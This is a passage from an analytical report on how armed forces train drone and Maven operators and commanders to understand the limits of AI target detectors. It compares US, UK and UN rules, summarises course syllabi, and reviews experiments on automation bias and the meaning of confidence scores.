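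IANS does not mention training among the deletions, but this is only weak evidence that the training clause survived. Even if it did, the other cuts would affect training. Instructors can teach crews to anticipate a weapon's mistakes only if the weapon behaves fairly predictably. Traceability would help instructors find out afterwards why it marked a particular bus. And if nobody has to review a target before an attack, a state has less reason to train people to review targets well.

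Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the weakened report was still enough of a basis to negotiate a treaty. The decision fell to the convention's review conference in November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority of states initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and on 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold describes this instrument as having no clear content or settled legal status, so the conference did not create a binding duty to train operators. Any later duty would need the agreement of every participating state, including Russia and the United States.

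### How the rules compare

The table leaves out the review conference's planned instrument because its content is still open.

| | US Directive 3000.09 | UK JSP 936 | UN expert group report, 2023 | UN draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs training | Operators and commanders; certification covers operators only | All staff working with AI; users include those deciding whether to employ a system | Operators | Operators and the chain of command |
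| In what | Capabilities, limits, doctrine and tactics | Behaviour, performance, limits, edge cases and work without the automation | Not specified in Digital Watch's summary | Capabilities, limits and likely effects |
| To what standard | Enough to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Suitably qualified and experienced" | "Adequate" | "Appropriate" |
| When retraining is due | Periodic review of the course; no interval for individuals | Staff must be competent, but no set interval | No interval in the summary | No interval in the training clause |
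| Does the duty bind? | Yes, within the department | Yes for training in general; the details are mostly recommendations | No | No; it was a negotiating draft |

The texts are most alike on what people should learn, and all of them are weak on retraining them. JSP 936 offers the best starting point. Engineers who update a model must test its old behaviour as well as the new, to catch any abilities it has lost, and users must take part in testing a retrained system. A few users could discover, for example, that a new detector mistakes snow-covered tractors for armoured vehicles. Developers must supply information about a model's known errors, but JSP 936 sets no deadline for retraining the rest of the crews.

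In *Box IV* (2026), a March statement to the expert group, Stop Killer Robots wanted states to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the start of one part of the UN draft, which would make the measures in that part legally binding. A binding duty to train operators would be harder for a government to drop, but requiring "appropriate" training would still leave the standard open.

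### Are the clauses too general to break?

If a service trained its drone operators with a 40-minute video about the detector's limits and never had them practise with its mistakes, it would be hard to show that this broke any of the four texts. An American service could certify that its operators had been trained, British leaders could decide that theirs were sufficiently competent, and a government following the UN draft could call the video appropriate. Critics can fairly argue that rules like these prevent almost nothing except a complete lack of training.

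Defenders would reply that the details belong in service manuals. The reasons for leaving them out of Directive 3000.09 apply even more to an international text, which may take years to amend. There is also a case for secrecy, since an enemy who knew that a detector missed trucks under netting would hide more trucks that way.

This defence depends on someone having to write the manual and someone else being able to check it. JSP 936 partly meets these conditions. Senior AI officers must establish suitable roles with clearly defined responsibilities and competencies, and the annual assurance statement needs auditable evidence. If nobody had defined what a drone operator must be able to do, even an auditor who knew nothing about drones would have good evidence of a breach. In the United States, three senior officials verify the training before some weapons enter service, but many semi-autonomous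 weapons do not need this check. The UN training clause would leave writing and checking the manual to each government.

General rules would be easier to enforce if they required each service to write a standard for each weapon, retest operators by a set date, and decide which model changes cancel a qualification. Governments could publish those dates and conditions while keeping the list of model errors secret.

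## What operators and commanders are taught about model limits

The courses that armed forces have publicly described mostly cover AI in general or how to use a particular piece of software. They include much less about the mistakes a specific model makes.

### A staff college elective and a NATO handbook

The US Army's Command and General Staff College, which educates mid-career officers, ran a new elective called AI Basics in the 2026 academic year. According to the U.S. Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*, the course opened with the question of how many students knew how their rifle worked. Lt. Col. Timothy Williams, an instructor, called AI "just another weapon system" and wants officers to have a similar understanding of how it works.

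The course mainly covers large language models, software that generates text. Over 48 hours, students learn how these models process text and then build agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Soldier Systems' *Army Data Researchers Reshape Soldier-AI Collaboration to Strengthen, Accelerate Battlefield Planning* (2026), a news page that also carries the Army's full account of the elective, reports that 130 students enrolled. Nearly two-thirds of them had little or no experience using AI in operations, and they included chaplains and medical officers. A Zambian officer in the course built a tool to help soldiers understand doctrine. The account mentions no exam, although an instructor said that everyone met the learning objectives.

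*The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026), published by NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, explains machine learning to commanders and staff officers in about 50 pages. It covers how engineers build and evaluate models, how biased data distort them, and why people trust them too much. The handbook is not NATO policy, and it has no exercises or test.

One of the handbook's most useful lessons is that accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct, can mislead when events are rare. If an event occurs in 0.1% of cases, a model that always predicts it won't occur is 99.9% accurate but never detects it. The handbook therefore also explains recall, the share of real targets that the model detects, and precision, the share of its detections that are real targets.

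### Training for Maven's users

The Maven Smart System is Palantir software that combines drone video, satellite images, troop records and other data, and detects objects in the imagery. Commanders and their staff use it to choose targets, but it does not fire weapons. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said its users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official said it had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran.

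Access has sometimes grown faster than the plans for using it. From 1 October, the Marine Corps opened Maven Smart System accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the covered commands, with an updated implementation plan to follow separately (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

The Army was developing a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for Maven operators in March. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) also describes a week of instruction for trainers, plans to add Maven to officer education, and a forthcoming single training plan. It does not list the operator course's topics or describe how instructors will test students.

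Three documents dated March 2026 give more detail: U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Course Syllabus — SL 1* (2026), *Course Syllabus — SL 4B* (2026) and *MSS Training Hub* (2026). They need caution because they are marked as drafts, their origin is unconfirmed, and they are on a website outside the military's .mil domain. At best they show what one command planned to teach, not what its instructors taught.

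| Draft course | Audience | Length | Topics | Exercises and assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven user | All soldiers, officers and civilians in the command | 8 hours | Login, dashboards, status updates, charts and classification; 45 minutes on querying an AI tool and the limits of its output | Find and export data on equipment readiness; pass five of six tasks, including three compulsory ones |
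| Fires (artillery and other fire support) | Fire support and targeting officers, and artillery and mortar leaders | 24 hours over three days, after three earlier courses | Target lists, coordination measures, damage assessment and stale data | Four-hour practical exercise; pass five of six tasks, including two compulsory ones; written test with an 80% pass mark |
| Senior leaders | Battalion commanders, command sergeants major and equivalent or higher ranks | 1 day | What Maven produces, who governs it, and questions to ask about data and AI | A demonstration, but no hands-on use and no test in the schedule |

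The user course tests whether people can operate the software. In the exercise, a student playing a brigade staff officer finds the battalion whose equipment is in the worst condition. None of the six tasks requires the student to judge an AI output, and the syllabus tells students that the exercise tests "interface use, not trusting the AI output". The 45-minute block also seems to cover an AI assistant that answers queries, not the software that detects objects in imagery.

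The fires course has a better exercise, in which reports of battle damage stop arriving partway through. The student has to work out which targets lack current information and explain the gap to the officers choosing targets, rather than try to repair the feed. A student who fails this task fails the exercise.

The written test, U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Post-Test — SL 4B* (2026), includes a similar problem. A report places an important enemy vehicle in an area that Maven is watching, but the automatic alert has not gone off. According to the answer key, operators should not take the missing alert as confirmation that the vehicle is absent. The same reasoning applies when a detector misses a truck, but the likely cause in the test problem is a data fault or a wrong setting. Neither the fires syllabus nor the test covers a detector that mislabels an object. The command's three-day intelligence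 course, outlined in U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Course Syllabus — SL 4A* (2026), may cover it, since intelligence staff are more likely to work with the imagery.

Sometimes even less information is public about the crews of particular weapons. XTEND makes the SCORPIO 1000 strike drone and promotes its AI software as greatly reducing the training operators need. In a July 2026 press release carried by Soldier Systems, the company reports that a British parachute battalion's drone platoon operated five of the drones in an exercise without XTEND's support. The release does not give the length or content of the platoon's course, or describe any test, so an outsider cannot tell whether the soldiers ever saw the software make a mistake. The British Army may have a detailed syllabus that it does not publish.

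### Failures that a syllabus should cover

Instructors can teach the main kinds of mistakes a model makes, and show examples from the system itself, even without a complete list. The table gives an invented example of each kind, with a check an operator could make and a decision a commander could make beforehand.

| Failure | Example | Operator's check | Commander's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects or terrain | A detector built on desert images labels a snow-covered log pile as a vehicle | Look for wheels, tracks and engine heat | Use the weapon only in terrain where testers have tried it |
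| Weather and sensor faults | At dawn a truck is as warm as the ground, so the infrared detector misses it | Compare the infrared and visible pictures | Delay the search until conditions improve |
| Decoys and camouflage | An inflatable launcher gets a box and a real one under netting does not | Look for tyre marks, heat and movement | Require evidence from a second type of sensor |
| Civilian objects that resemble targets | A crane lorry with its boom lowered gets the label "rocket launcher" | Look for a cab, site markings and workers | Exclude building sites from the search area |
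| Stale data | A launcher has left since the last image, and a bus has parked in its place | Read the time of the last detection | Set a maximum age for target data |
| Lost link | The video freezes after launch while the drone flies on | Recognise a frozen picture and know what the drone will do next | Choose an approach that avoids civilian areas |

*Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets* reports that Maven's software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that it did worse outside deserts because its training data emphasised them. These figures date from about 2024, and newer models may do better. But the US military was already using the technology in operations, including to locate rocket launchers in Yemen, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

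Unfamiliar objects can also appear where a model is already in use. Chochtoulas and colleagues give the example of a model that accurately identifies fourth-generation combat aircraft. It may become less reliable as air forces adopt fifth-generation aircraft, which were rarer in its training data, and again when a sixth generation enters service.

Stale data and lost links are easier to teach than the other four failures because they also affect ordinary software and usually leave a visible sign, such as an old timestamp or a frozen picture. When a detector mistakes a crane for a launcher, the screen looks the same as it does when the detector is right. The draft course on fires tests students on the two easier failures. An instructor could adapt its exercise by leaving the feed running and adding a wrong label for the student to catch.

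### What operators need in seconds and commanders need beforehand

An operator with ten seconds to judge a detection box needs a short rule based on something visible, such as "In farmland, look for a tow bar before accepting 'armoured vehicle'." A warning like "This model is weak on agricultural equipment" is too vague because it doesn't tell the operator what to check. The operator also needs to know how to reject the target and what happens if the link fails. Confidence scores can help too, provided the operator has learned what they mean for that model.

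A commander has more time and needs to know how many mistakes to expect in a given place over a given period. Suppose testers show a detector 100 armoured vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. It marks 80 of the armoured vehicles and wrongly marks 50 of the civilian ones:

- recall = 80 ÷ 100 = 80%
- precision = 80 ÷ (80 + 50) = about 62%.

The commander now considers using the detector in a valley with 10 armoured vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. If the error rates stay the same, it will mark 8 armoured vehicles and 50 civilian ones. Recall is still 80%, but precision falls to 8 ÷ 58, or about 14%. Most of the boxes are wrong because real targets are rarer in the valley, even though the model is no worse than before.

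False detections also increase the longer the system runs. If another 1,000 civilian vehicles enter the valley every hour, each extra hour adds about 50 false detections. If the weapon selects its own targets, the commander has to allow for these beforehand by choosing a different place, a shorter period or a type of target that the model rarely confuses with civilian vehicles.

Commanders and their staff also have to judge whether reports that agree are independent. U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Concepts Guide — SL 4B Companion* (2026) defines a target as "confirmed" if at least two independent sources positively identify it, and "suspected" if only one source has reported it. Two drones running the same detector may misidentify the same trailer in the same way, so staff who count them as independent sources could wrongly confirm it as a target.

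Chochtoulas and colleagues suggest that commanders set a performance threshold in advance. If a model falls below it, the commander decides whether to accept the risk, retrain the model or use something else. The senior leaders' course in the Maven drafts includes a 45-minute session on questions to ask about data products, staff and AI. That session would be a good place to practise this decision.

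### Turning test results into lessons

Much of the content of such lessons should come from testing. A model card is a short document that describes a model's purpose, training data, test results and known limits. In the Maven drafts, model cards appear in a manual for senior engineers, U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *TM-50M — Advanced Machine Learning Engineering* (2026). The manual also warns that engineers who compress a model to run on smaller hardware must test it again, because the original's scores no longer apply. An operator whose drone carries the compressed version needs to know whether the scores are for that version or the original.

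To turn a model card into a lesson, an instructor could first split the results by terrain, weather and object type. A model with an overall recall of 80% might find 95% of objects in open desert but 40% in forest. The instructor could then mix images of real misses and false alarms with correct detections, and have operators decide which labels to accept. The most common errors could become short rules for the console and estimates for mission planning.

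Secrecy makes model limits harder to teach. Chochtoulas and colleagues point out that data from real missions are often classified or subject to national restrictions, so engineers train many models on data from peacetime or test ranges. Operators may also be unable to share mission details with a company or an ally. An instructor may therefore have many examples of model errors from test ranges but very few from combat.

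Companies may also limit what instructors see by treating training data and detailed results as trade secrets and providing only an overall score. Chochtoulas and colleagues warn buyers about overfit models, which do very well on their training data but poorly on new data. An instructor who has only the overall score cannot check for overfitting or show students where the model fails.

### General literacy or training on one system

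People disagree about how much of this training should be general. A general course can reach a large force quickly, and it stays useful when the model changes.

A little knowledge of AI may lead people to trust it too much. Chochtoulas and colleagues cite research in which people with moderate knowledge tended to do so. This is a concern for programmes that aim to give everyone moderate knowledge, though it does not prove that a short course causes overtrust. Experiments that test the effects of such teaching are better evidence.

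*An AI-Ready Military Workforce* (Cruickshank, 2023) proposes different levels of training for different jobs, much as every soldier learns first aid but few become surgeons. Most people would be users, who need to understand the basics of machine learning and notice when their system is malfunctioning. Because systems malfunction in different ways, Cruickshank suggests teaching users how to spot malfunctions when their unit receives new equipment.

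Others want much more training for people who help choose targets. The Cipher Brief's *Guns Don't Kill People and Neither Do Robots Yet* reports that a Navy officer in Manson's book on Maven argues that such soldiers should train as if Maven were a weapons system. Hvylya's *Absolutely a Weapons System*, a secondhand account, identifies the officer as Emelia Probasco, a former fire control officer. It adds that operators of older automated weapons spent weeks at dedicated schools learning how those weapons fail.

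Giving all 100,000 Maven users one extra week of training would take about 2,000 person-years. Many users probably never decide whether a detection is a target, so the extra week makes the most sense for those who do and for weapon crews. Everyone else could take a short general course.

System-specific lessons also go out of date when the model changes. The draft Maven programme in U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Program of Instruction* (2026) provides for a review once a year or after a major platform update. A new detector might not count as a major update if the user interface stays the same, and the course could keep describing the old detector's mistakes for up to a year.

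## Experiments on teaching people where a model fails

A good course should teach operators to accept a learned model's output when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers have tried several ways of teaching this, mostly with students and paid online workers. Some methods reduced one kind of mistake but not another, so it matters which mistakes each experiment measured.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

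The over-reliance rate is the share of the model's wrong outputs that a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its correct outputs that the person rejects.

Suppose a detector labels 100 objects as armoured vehicles and is right about 80 of them. The table gives invented results for operators before training and after two different courses.

| | Right labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions (of 100) |
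|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76 | 16 | 5% | 80% | 80 |
| After a lecture on AI's dangers | 48 | 10 | 40% | 50% | 58 |
| After practice with the detector's mistakes | 72 | 5 | 10% | 25% | 87 |

The lecture made operators reject more labels, both correct and false. They caught more of the false ones, but they would have done better by accepting all 100 labels. An evaluator who counted only acceptances, which fell from 92 to 58, might have called the lecture a success. A questionnaire about trust could be misleading in the same way, since lower trust helps only when the label is wrong.

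Counting correct decisions treats accepting a false label and rejecting a true one as equally bad, though they may not be. An operator who accepts a false label on a bus can kill civilians, while one who rejects a true label on a launcher can leave it free to fire. A service therefore needs to measure the rate of each mistake and decide how to weigh them.

Neither rate covers targets that the software fails to mark. Psychologists call accepting a wrong output an error of commission, and failing to act because the automation gave no alert an error of omission. A comparison group with no automation also helps. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Those who relied only on their instruments had a much higher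 response rate than those with the aid.

### Why some mistakes are easier to learn

People can learn some patterns of error just by working with a model. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this with a game about an assembly line. A simulated AI called Marvin advised online workers on whether each object was defective. The workers could accept the advice or press a button that supplied the right answer. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore earned money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time, because 0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16.

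The workers had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning Marvin's error boundary, the line between the cases it got right and those it got wrong. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying.

Workers earned more when Marvin's errors followed one simple pattern, such as red squares, than when they followed two, such as red squares and small circles. Earnings generally fell as the objects gained more visible features. In one case, Marvin was wrong about small circles, but the worker first learned to distrust only small red circles and then lost money on blue ones. The worker needed about 45 rounds to learn that colour was irrelevant. Similarly, an operator who has seen a detector mislabel green trailers could wrongly trust its label for a white one.

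The consistency of Marvin's errors also affected workers' choices. As long as Marvin made errors only within the pattern, the share of workers making the best choice rose towards 100%, even if Marvin was sometimes right within the pattern. In another version, Marvin was wrong 85% of the time within the pattern and 15% of the time outside it, and the share stayed near 50%. The payoffs may explain part of this, because accepting outside the pattern earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so workers gained little from finding the best rule.

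Real detectors probably make many scattered mistakes like these. Bansal and colleagues recommend considering a slightly less accurate model if its errors are simpler and more consistent, because the person and the model together may then do better. A service therefore has a reason to involve instructors when it chooses between two detectors. The evidence is still limited. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper published in July 2026, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

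### Stating the accuracy and describing the weak spots

The simplest lesson is to tell people the model's overall accuracy. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) summarises a 2019 study by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, which found that the stated accuracy changed how much people trusted a model, but that the effect faded quickly once they had seen the model work.

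An overall accuracy figure also doesn't help an operator choose which labels to reject. If an operator knows only that a detector is right 80% of the time, and accepting a wrong label is as bad as rejecting a right one, the best policy is to accept every label and make 20 mistakes in 100.

A more useful lesson describes the cases where the model does badly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call such descriptions "behavior descriptions". Developers test how the model performs on particular groups of cases and tell users the results.

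Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gave everyone in their experiment a card of this kind. The task was to decide whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. The card listed the AI's accuracy as 78% overall, 90% for images with more than five traffic lights and 62% for images with one to four. People who had the card and the AI's help, but no further lessons, answered 77.2% of the images correctly. The AI alone scored 79.0% and people working alone scored 78.5%, so people with the AI and the card did no better than either alone. No group used the AI without the card, so the card may still have helped a little.

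The 62% figure also shows that usable descriptions are hard to write. To apply it, a person has to know how many traffic lights are in the image, which is nearly the question they are trying to answer.

### Lessons chosen by algorithm

An instructor with 10,000 test images can show a class only a few of them. Both experiments by Mozannar and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which ones to show.

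The 2021 method assumes that people start with a rule of thumb about when to trust the AI and change it only for cases similar to examples they have studied. The algorithm picks examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that would most reduce the errors the person and the AI make together. If people learn exactly as the method assumes and every lesson holds without exception, the chosen examples produce at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the improvement that the best set of the same size would.

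Mozannar and colleagues tested the 2021 method on 150 online workers, 50 in each of three groups. The workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages with help from a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Trainees worked through nine examples. For each, they answered the question, saw whether they and the AI had been right, looked at two contrasting cases, and wrote down a rule. They then took a 15-question test, in which they could answer each question themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer.

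The trainees scored 58.2 out of 100 for how closely the wording of their answers matched the correct answers. An untrained group scored 57.6, so the training made no clear difference overall, although the untrained group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers during the test. The trainees scored higher on the questions they chose to answer themselves (67.6 against 57.6) and lower on those they handed to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). They were better at recognising when to work alone, but handed over more questions that the AI got wrong.

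Only 25 of the 50 trainees wrote down the right lessons. They scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other 25. The lessons may not have caused the difference, because more attentive people may both learn more and answer better. The result is still a useful warning for instructors, because half the class saw well-chosen examples and drew the wrong conclusion. Often the conclusion was too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good only at questions about musicians.

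The 2023 method therefore supplies the rule as well as the example:

1. A small group of people does the task alone and then with the AI, to establish how well they do and when they rely on it.
2. An algorithm groups similar images and looks for groups in which people rely on the AI too much or too little.
3. A language model describes each group in words. The system then finds images that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the language model revises it.
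4. Trainees try an image from each group, see the right answer, and read the description with advice to use or ignore the AI. They repeat the lessons they got wrong.

One such description was of a clear, uncongested highway at night. Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on the traffic-light images and on multiple-choice questions in various subjects. The image test had 50 people per condition. Some participants also saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI while they worked.

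| | Traffic lights: correct | Questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons, with live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, live recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the traffic-light task, the new lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, the only statistically significant gain over working with the AI without training. Lessons built on groups from another algorithm raised accuracy to 80.4%, but that gain could have been due to chance. People who had taken the new lessons used the AI's answer more often, in 25.5% of cases instead of 16.5%, which would count as a failure if the goal were to reduce reliance on the AI.

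The lessons did not help with the questions. The researchers suggest that this was because the AI was much better than the people, and because its written explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people could already tell when to be careful. Using a vehicle detector is more like the traffic-light task, since the detector produces a box and a score with no explanation. But one successful experiment on blurred road images is little to base a military course on, particularly as the participants took the test straight after the lessons.

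### Practising with failures

Another approach is to let trainees experience the automation failing. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, later excluding one for not following instructions. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

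All the students first spent four hours learning to find and fix faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the instructors warned everyone that it could fail. For half the group it worked perfectly during this training. For the other half it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter made sure they noticed.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed two faults and misdiagnosed a third:

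- When the aid first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to catch it in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with misses.
- At the second miss, the figures were 22% and 18%. One real failure had apparently taught the warned group what the warning had not.
- When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups.

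Practice with misses made students check the system more when the aid reported nothing wrong, but not when it gave a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which students who had met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did no extra checking when the aid reported nothing wrong.

A detector can mislabel objects or miss them entirely, so weapon crews need practice with both errors. If an instructor shows a crew only farm trailers labelled as armoured vehicles, the crew may learn to question labels but still not search the treeline for trucks the detector has missed.

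About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked up all the information that proved it wrong. An operator can likewise zoom in on a trailer, see the tow bar and still accept the label. Instructors therefore need to ask trainees both whether they checked and what they concluded.

These experiments were small, but the effect on the first miss was large. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is compatible with these results if "prevent" means eliminate. Even after practice, each miss still got past nearly one student in five, so a service should expect training to reduce these errors but should not rely on it as the only safeguard.

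### Does general knowledge of AI help?

The methods so far teach people about one system, but many military courses teach AI in general. NATO's handbook for commanders warned that moderate knowledge of AI may lead people to trust it too much. The largest experiment on this question, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

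Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft from partly hidden images, with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished testing and training.

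People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were somewhat wary of it, and had a 20% chance of changing their answer after receiving its advice. The chance was 25% for people with moderate experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

The count of changed answers includes people who took good advice, so it does not measure over-reliance alone. Only 25 people in the sample answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, which leaves little data at the top of the scale. The researchers measured what people already knew and did not teach them anything, so the result does not show what a short course would do.

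People who were better at the task itself were also less likely to change their answer after the AI's advice. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed it about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. This gives some support for teaching operators to recognise vehicles by eye before giving them a detector, as the spacecraft experiment did with faults.

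### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main comparison used the easier rounds with AI advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages are out of all trials in those rounds, including those where the advice was right, so they understate over-reliance as defined above. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

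The cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting correct advice. They rejected it in 44.4% of all trials, and the civilians did so in 45.1%. The true under-reliance rates must be higher, again because the totals include trials where the advice was wrong. Some participants may have rejected correct advice because they were confident in their first answer, without particularly distrusting the AI.

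Cadets also paid more attention than the matched civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had finished extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The civilians changed their answers almost equally often in both cases.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference in over-reliance, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Participants were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two surveys were three years apart. The civilians got 52% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, while the cadets got 77%. The gap in over-reliance remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the cadets may also have tried harder or cared more about the task. The experiment did not test errors of omission or compare different ways of training.

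### From volunteers to trained crews

It is reasonable to expect some of these results to hold for weapon crews. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Sorting aircraft in ten seconds is closer to some operators' work than most laboratory tasks are. Practice with failures also improved the performance of engineering students who, like a trained crew, had already learned to do the job by hand.

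The argument against applying these findings to weapon crews is that crews face danger, fatigue, an enemy trying to deceive them, and commanders who want an answer. No volunteer in these studies risked more than a few dollars or course credits. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed in visibility as well as time, so they don't isolate the effect of time pressure.

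Stress can also make trained people rely too little on a system. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. A course that only taught crews to be suspicious of the software would not have helped.

The most important difference between these experiments and the use of a real weapon system is probably how often the automation fails. The simulated AI in the 2021 teaching experiment was wrong on 8 of the 15 test questions, and the traffic-light detector was wrong about one image in five. A good weapon system might make far fewer mistakes. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than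 with one whose accuracy varied. People may therefore be more vigilant in experiments with frequent errors than they would be after weeks of correct labels.

The laboratory results are good enough to guide the design of a course, but not to predict how many mistakes its graduates will make. A service could learn more by randomly assigning crews to either a briefing or practice with seeded errors, then testing both groups some weeks later. Seeded errors are model mistakes that instructors place in an exercise. The trial would need many crews if errors were kept realistically rare. If 2% of a detector's labels are wrong, a crew that reviews 200 labels will see about four mistakes, which is too few to judge that crew. A hundred crews would see about 400 in total, enough to compare the two courses.

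## What a confidence score means to an operator

A crew may encounter only a few of a detector's mistakes in weeks of work, but a confidence score can appear beside every box on the screen. The score looks like a probability, and sometimes an operator can treat it as one, but the conditions for doing so often fail in the field without any change on the screen.

### How a model produces a score

A classifier is a learned model that picks one label for an image from a fixed list. It first computes a raw output for each label, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula then converts the raw outputs into scores that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For a list of n labels with raw outputs z₁ to zₙ:

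score for label k = exp(zₖ) ÷ [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The table shows the calculation for an invented image and a classifier with three labels.

| Label | Raw output | exp(raw output) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicle | 5.0 | 148.4 | 0.95 |
| Tractor | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.03 |
| Civilian truck | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.02 |
| Total | | 155.6 | 1.00 |

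Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, take the largest of these scores, here 0.95, as the model's confidence.

Only the differences between the raw outputs affect the scores. Raw outputs of −5, −8.5 and −9 would give the same three scores, so an image that matches every label poorly can score as highly as a clear image of an armoured vehicle. The scores also add up to 1 even if the right label is not on the list, so if the image shows a combine harvester, this classifier can only divide the total among its three labels.

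In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano discuss a headset that would show soldiers whether something is a threat, along with an estimate of the software's uncertainty. They caution that current target classifiers perform poorly in "open-set" conditions, meaning complex surroundings that no training dataset fully covers.

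Many object detectors score each label separately, using the sigmoid formula 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)), so the scores need not add up to 1. A harvester could in principle score close to zero on every label. A detector must also locate objects, which it does by proposing many boxes and giving each a label and a score.

The display threshold is a separate setting that someone has to choose, and a sensible threshold for one detector can be a poor one for another. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) found that the best thresholds clustered around 0.3 for the detector SSD-512 and around 0.7 for Faster R-CNN, and varied widely between types of object. A score of 0.5 could therefore be a fairly strong detection from SSD-512 but a weak one from Faster R-CNN.

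Some newer software produces its confidence score by asking a model that handles both images and text how certain it is. *Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search* (2026) compared six ways of asking GPT-4o-mini about 500 synthetic targets. The model was right 89% to 93% of the time with every method, but the quality of the confidence scores differed substantially. An operator could not tell from the score which method the engineers had used.

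### Why 0.95 is not a 95% chance of a lawful target

A vehicle detector's confidence score applies to a label such as "armoured vehicle", and no such label is enough to determine whether an attack would be lawful. The vehicle may belong to an ally, its crew may be surrendering, or it may be parked so close to a clinic that an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians.

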